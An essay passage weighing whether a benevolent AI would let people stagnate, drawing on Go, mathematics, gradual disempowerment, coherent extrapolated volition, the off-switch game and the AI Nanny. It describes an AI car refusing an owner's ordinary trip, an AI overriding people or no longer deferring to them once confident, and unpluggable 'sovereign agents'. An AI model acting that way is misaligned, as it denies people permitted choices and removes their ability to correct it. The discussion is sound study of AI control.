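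Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which status depends on publishing a result first, and to hire people based on talks, oral examinations and long discussions. This would reward people for what they understand, whoever or whatever found the proof. It is the most constructive of these proposals, and it resembles what happened in Go, where nobody expects the champion to beat the machine. But people who loved discovery would have to find something else to love in mathematics, and the survey suggests that many would refuse. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a starker fear: "If we don’t adapt, there’s just no more math in 50 years."

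### How far the evidence carries over

All of these people live in a world that still needs people. A Polish doctor has to find adenomas when the AI is off, and a Go professional earns a living from tournaments. If machines did everything reliably, a doctor's lost skill would harm no patients. But the doctor would still lose something worth having, and everyone else would have one fewer person able to judge whether the machine was working correctly.

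The evidence also covers only short periods and people who learned their skills before they had the machine. The doctors' results changed within three months, and mathematicians have had less than a year to adjust. Even in chess, most strong players have had human teachers, rivals and some hope of a career. The evidence therefore doesn't show what would happen to children whose grandparents never needed to learn anything. Children practise scales partly because adults insist, and adults insist partly because they think the skill will be useful one day.

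The Go and chess results still justify some optimism about individuals. Many people will work hard at something a machine does far better, and can improve by learning from it, but we cannot tell from these results how many would choose to. Chess has attracted 100 million registered players, but most people have never cared for it, and a large and brilliant minority could live alongside an idle majority.

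The evidence is less encouraging for civilisation. Human Go has improved since 2016 largely because people learned from what the programs had found, and the most advanced knowledge of the game now comes from the programs. Mathematics seems to be moving the same way. If that happened in every field, human culture could still grow richer as people learned from machines, but people would no longer be the first to discover anything. Those who pursue an activity for its own sake would lose little, while those who want to discover something new to everyone would need another reason to continue.

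## Would a truly benevolent AI let people stagnate?

An AI that wished people well would presumably notice if they were losing their reasons to learn and act, and would try to help. So it can seem that stagnation under a benevolent AI is impossible, because the description contradicts itself:

1. A benevolent AI wants people to have good lives.
2. Developing and governing oneself are both part of a good life.
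3. So a benevolent AI wants people to develop and to govern themselves.
4. A superintelligence in control of the world can secure what it wants for people.
5. So under a benevolent superintelligence, people would keep developing and governing themselves.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell came close to this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested machines that understood how much people value autonomy and competence might refuse to do everything for them, but added that lazy and short-sighted people might object.

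Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good will reject premise 2. Most people would probably accept it but add that safety, health and kindness matter too, so a benevolent AI might give up some human development to protect those. Premise 4 has a different weakness. A superintelligence could give people teachers, time and hard problems, but it could not give them control over their future while keeping the power to take that control back. It would have to step down to secure their self-government. If the argument works, it shows that a benevolent AI would not stay in charge for long.

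The word "truly" can also make the claim empty, by defining a benevolent AI as one that never lets people stagnate. People could still stagnate under an AI that engineers sincerely tried to make helpful, because the engineers had too narrow an idea of a good life, the AI's aims conflicted, or people voluntarily gave up making their own decisions.

### Too narrow an idea of a good life

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compared human values to a sum with hundreds of terms, one for each thing people care about. If programmers give an AI only the first ten terms, including health and freedom from pain, it will pursue those ten and sacrifice anything left out, such as liberty. Yudkowsky gives Williamson's humanoids as an example.

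*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) gives a more everyday case, in which a very intelligent self-driving car aims to prevent harm to its passengers and everyone else on the road. On a rainy Sunday night, it refuses to take its owner to his best friend's birthday party. The car may be right about the roads, but it doesn't take the value of the party into account.

Yudkowsky thought this kind of failure was unlikely in practice, because anyone careless enough to stop at ten values would probably get the programming wrong too. For example, an AI meant to make people smile would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Comfortable stagnation requires engineers who can make an AI do exactly what they specify but who give it too few values.

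Companies now train models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models have plenty of information about how much people value liberty. But a model won't necessarily act on that information, because training might reward something narrower, such as how satisfied users feel at the end of a conversation.

Adding personal growth to the AI's goals would not be enough, because an AI that valued growth above everything else might force people to study or practise skills against their will. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that actively supports human flourishing, warns that such systems can become paternalistic if they push people towards a few approved values and present this as kindness. It proposes letting people and communities decide for themselves what wellbeing means. That protects self-government, but the AI would then have to accept a community whose idea of wellbeing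 included no growth.

### Protecting people from one another

Even an AI that understood human values perfectly might restrict people, because some of its aims would conflict. To prevent anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, for example, it would have to find out who was trying and stop them.

Weapons raise the same problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculated that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. If a few people could build such a swarm in secret, an AI that wanted everyone else to survive would have to monitor hangars and probably many smaller private buildings. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI surveillance could help an authoritarian government identify dissenters, but could also help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup.

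This gives a kind AI a good reason to keep some power over people, but not to let them stagnate. Under a ban on engineered plagues, people could still learn Greek, reform a parliament or study distant galaxies. An AI that valued human self-government would also have a reason to keep its bans few and its inspections narrow. For example, a sensor might report only whether a laboratory held a forbidden virus.

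Some development would still stop. If people could use the same biology to cure a disease or start a plague, the AI might have to close a whole branch of science to them. People could also enhance themselves only up to a point, as under Tegmark's dictator.

### Losing control without a ruler

The argument that the scenario contradicts itself assumes that an AI is in charge and can protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever seizes power.

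They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The other, easier to overlook, is that these systems need people. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits how much damage it can do before it dies out.

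If AI did most of the work, these pressures would weaken even if nobody lost any legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on human review of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept human officials and officers might fall behind its rivals.

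A remedy in one area can also make another worse. Suppose a parliament taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People can still buy what they want, but they lose political power because the state no longer depends on their work for its revenue, and they depend on the state for nearly everything they have.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose communities have little influence over the states around them. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Only relative disempowerment would leave people comfortable, and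 the comparison suggests that human culture could then keep developing even though people would be obsolete and increasingly subordinate.

Making each AI loyal to its user would not prevent this. If ten thousand companies each ask a loyal AI how to cut costs, each AI may correctly advise replacing some managers with software, without anyone asking what happens when all the companies follow the advice. But AI advisers that cared about their users' long-term interests could warn them about the trend and help them negotiate an agreement to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their remedies, along with required human oversight, taxes on AI income and regular measurement of how many important decisions people still make. They expect limits on AI mostly to delay the problem, because the more a limit costs, the more tempting it is to evade. They also say that nobody has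 a concrete and plausible plan.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, says such scenarios all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness in the harsher version, since people who could no longer afford food might well wreck the data centres or vote to close them. It matters less if everyone is getting richer, because then hardly anyone has a reason to revolt.

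People can hand over decisions without losing them for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. A city that lets an AI plan its bus routes can take the job back as long as somebody there still knows how to plan a route, but after forty years perhaps nobody will.

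### Giving up decisions to a good adviser

Krook's paper is more directly about benevolence, because its AI always acts in humanity's best interests. As the AI gets better at more things, people let it choose their dinner, then their job, then whom to date. Anyone who decides for themselves gets a worse result. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take their decisions back. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals who described 936 uses of generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing. The survey relies on self-reports, and it can't establish cause and effect.

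Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of a person's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and toured the world during that time. The comparison captures how it might feel for a capable adult to have no say over her own money or daily schedule. Unlike Spears, though, people who drifted into dependence on an AI would have chosen each step, and they might have no court that could end the arrangement.

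Two of Krook's assumptions are also in tension. He assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, but also that it will become "illogical" for people to go on making their own decisions. If autonomy is worth more than any reward, handing it over would be illogical, and an AI that wanted what was best for people would refuse to take it. The scenario makes sense only if people give up their autonomy by mistake, in steps too small to worry about, and the AI lets them.

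A benevolent AI should perhaps let people stagnate if they choose to. Suppose a woman thinks carefully for a year and then asks an AI to make every choice for her from now on. Refusing would override the most important decision she has ever made, but if the AI agrees, she might never develop again. Premise 2 included both development and self-government in a good life, but here she can have only one of them, however wise the AI is. The AI could agree for a year at a time, explain its choices and hand control back whenever she asked, but she could still choose to continue and stagnate.

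This case weakens the claim of contradiction more than a badly designed AI does, because nothing in it has gone wrong. A whole society would stagnate this way only if very many people made the same request. Some surely would, but nobody knows how many.

### Goodwill without rule

Several writers have tried to design an AI that would help people without becoming their permanent ruler. Their proposals differ on who could correct the AI, when its power would end, and what people would still decide.

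| Proposal | Who can correct it once it is running | When its power ends | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Nobody directly, because it follows its own estimate of what people would want | When the AI finds that people's decisions match that estimate | How to live, within a few general rules |
| Russell's uncertain AI | The people it serves, as long as it is unsure what they want | No fixed date | Whatever they show they want to decide |
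| AI Nanny | A strong majority, if the AI predicts that they would object | Within 200 years | Most things, except whether to develop dangerous technology |
| AI that only blocks catastrophes | Whoever may change its list of catastrophes, if anyone | When the dangers end, which may be never | Everything that is not on the list |

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition". His simplest example of volition is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to get box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would estimate what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave the choice open where they were unpredictable or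 conflicted.

Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. Humanity's estimated volition could replace the whole system or switch it off. He hoped it would give people "a breathing space to grow up", and that they would vote directly on their future once their decisions no longer conflicted with their volitions.

Yudkowsky also saw the risk of stagnation. He already favoured the kind of general rules that he later defended in *Free to Optimize*, and wanted them to be simple enough for everyone to learn. He thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophy. If they always asked the AI, then when it tried to predict what they would conclude by themselves, it would find only that they would ask it.

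The proposal does worse at letting people correct the AI. Before the launch, the programmers could cancel it, or a "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but nobody could do either afterwards. Yudkowsky believes that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, you should stop claiming to act on the friend's behalf. He does not hold the AI to the same rule, so it could override living people based on what they might want if they were wiser. It would also decide when they were ready to vote. He admitted that, as he then understood the proposal, the extrapolated versions of 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

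In his later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident they can align an AI with complicated goals.

Russell's proposal gives living people more say, at least at first. His AI's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, showed mathematically that this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to let people switch it off.

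For example, an AI might estimate that an action has a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing her 10 units of harm. If it acts at once, the expected benefit is 2 units. If it asks her first, and she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it would help. The expected benefit then rises to 6 units, so the AI does better by leaving her in control.

That advantage disappears as the AI gets to know her. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting without asking is worth 9 units. Asking an owner who judges wrongly one time in ten is worth only 8.5, because she will sometimes block a good action. A superintelligence that had studied someone for twenty years might rarely have a reason to listen to her. To keep her in control, its designers would have to make it value her right to decide as well as the quality of the result.

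An AI that learns what people want from what they do may also misjudge them. If a man spends every evening on the sofa, the AI gets plenty of evidence that he likes the sofa, but much less that he wishes he had learned the piano. Russell thought the main remedy for this sort of enfeeblement would have to be cultural, with people coming to admire ability and independence more than ease.

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its tasks would be to abolish disease and scarcity and to prevent dangerous technologies, including a premature superintelligence, while people worked out what to do next. It would avoid any action that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood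 its goals.

Goertzel's proposal is unusual in having a deadline, since the Nanny must give up control within 200 years. But it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. Two hundred years is about eight generations, so most people who lived under the Nanny would never see it end, and they would have to trust that a machine able to defeat any army would give up control on schedule.

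The most modest design is an AI that only blocks catastrophes, roughly Tegmark's gatekeeper with a longer list of forbidden acts. It would stop a nuclear war or an engineered plague and leave everything else to people, including poverty, bad government and smaller wars. People would still have good reason to keep developing, since they would have to solve most of their problems themselves.

Such an AI would have to interpret its list, and the boundaries are vague. People would easily agree that a plague is a catastrophe, but would find it much harder to agree about a popular religion that tells its followers not to have children. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a version in which people still write the rules. Countries sign a treaty, and AI systems that everyone can inspect enforce it. They also warn that such commitments could last indefinitely. A treaty that expired unless people renewed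 it would give every generation a say.

Sparrow would object to all four designs unless people could overthrow the AI. If they couldn't, the catastrophe blocker with an expiring treaty seems the best protection against stagnation, but it also allows the most suffering.

### Whether an AI should improve on present morality

Coherent extrapolated volition would let an AI act on moral views that nobody holds yet. Yudkowsky saw this as a large part of its appeal. People once thought slavery was normal, and he expected later generations to be just as horrified by something people do now, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages or even sending children to school. Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* that permanently giving an AI people's present moral beliefs would preserve their mistakes and prevent further moral progress.

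The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed in a 2015 review of the book. He thought it much safer for an AI to stay within standards that people already recognise, and he suggested a rule. People would choose admirable men and women, all of them dead so that the AI could not flatter or threaten them into changing their minds. The AI would do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

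Each side is right about a danger in the other's position. A group of admirable people who died before 1700 would probably have disapproved of votes for women, so Davis's rule could cause moral stagnation even while science and art flourished. But if an AI announces that it has discovered a better morality, ordinary people cannot tell a real discovery from a fault in its programming. Yudkowsky noted that even a Last Judge would find this hard, since someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been so shocked by interracial marriage that he cancelled that future.

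A compromise would be to let an AI argue for moral changes but let people decide whether to adopt them. Change would be slower, so some victims of present wrongs would wait longer for relief. But people would still do the moral thinking, which is one of the more important activities they might otherwise give up.

### Decisions that can wait for a superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject what they call an "all or nothing" view, which holds that people can postpone all these questions. On this view, if an AI is misaligned, nothing else people decided will matter, and if it is aligned, they can ask it what to do.

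They accept that some problems can wait. Searching by hand for a drug has limited value if AI will soon find it much faster. Other decisions have to be made before a superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use less advanced AI to seize a country, and nobody could then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

Some opportunities also disappear. As long as nobody knows who will lead in AI, America and China could each gain from promising to share power, since most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one has won, it has little reason to make that promise. Negotiating treaties and training people both take years. If people are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will rely partly on what they already know.

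MacAskill and Moorhouse think the problems raised by technology for shaping human preferences can mostly wait, because the technology will probably arrive late. That seems too relaxed, because an AI or a government that could change what people want could make them want to obey it, and their consent would then be meaningless. An early rule against altering people's desires without their agreement would have few downsides.

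Their test is mainly about timing, but some decisions should perhaps stay with people even if a superintelligence arrives in time to make them. An AI might forecast very accurately how a couple's life would go with and without a child, but the couple would still have to decide which life they wanted. A society has similar choices to make about how much risk or inequality to accept. If people handed over those choices too, they could stop governing themselves, even if the AI's answers were excellent.

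### Statements on human control in 2026

OpenAI's leaders moved towards keeping people involved during 2026. The previous autumn, the company had announced the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) instead expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of the research by then, working alongside people. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes this plan as much more cautious than the earlier goal. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling", and called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary.

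Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that by September, Altman suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the pace from then on.

Axios also reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects "sovereign agents", AI systems running in so many places that nobody could unplug them. In that sense, they would have no human owner. If Ball is right, people could lose control of other AI systems even if a company kept every promise about its own models.

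An international body with the power to slow AI development could give people more time to prevent an AI from taking control, but it would help much less if people gradually stopped using the control they have.

Working alongside AI could keep people involved every day, but only if they really make decisions. An official who approves four hundred AI recommendations a day and has never rejected one is in charge on paper, but may not be in practice. Checks could include how often officials overrule the AI and whether they could still do the work without it.
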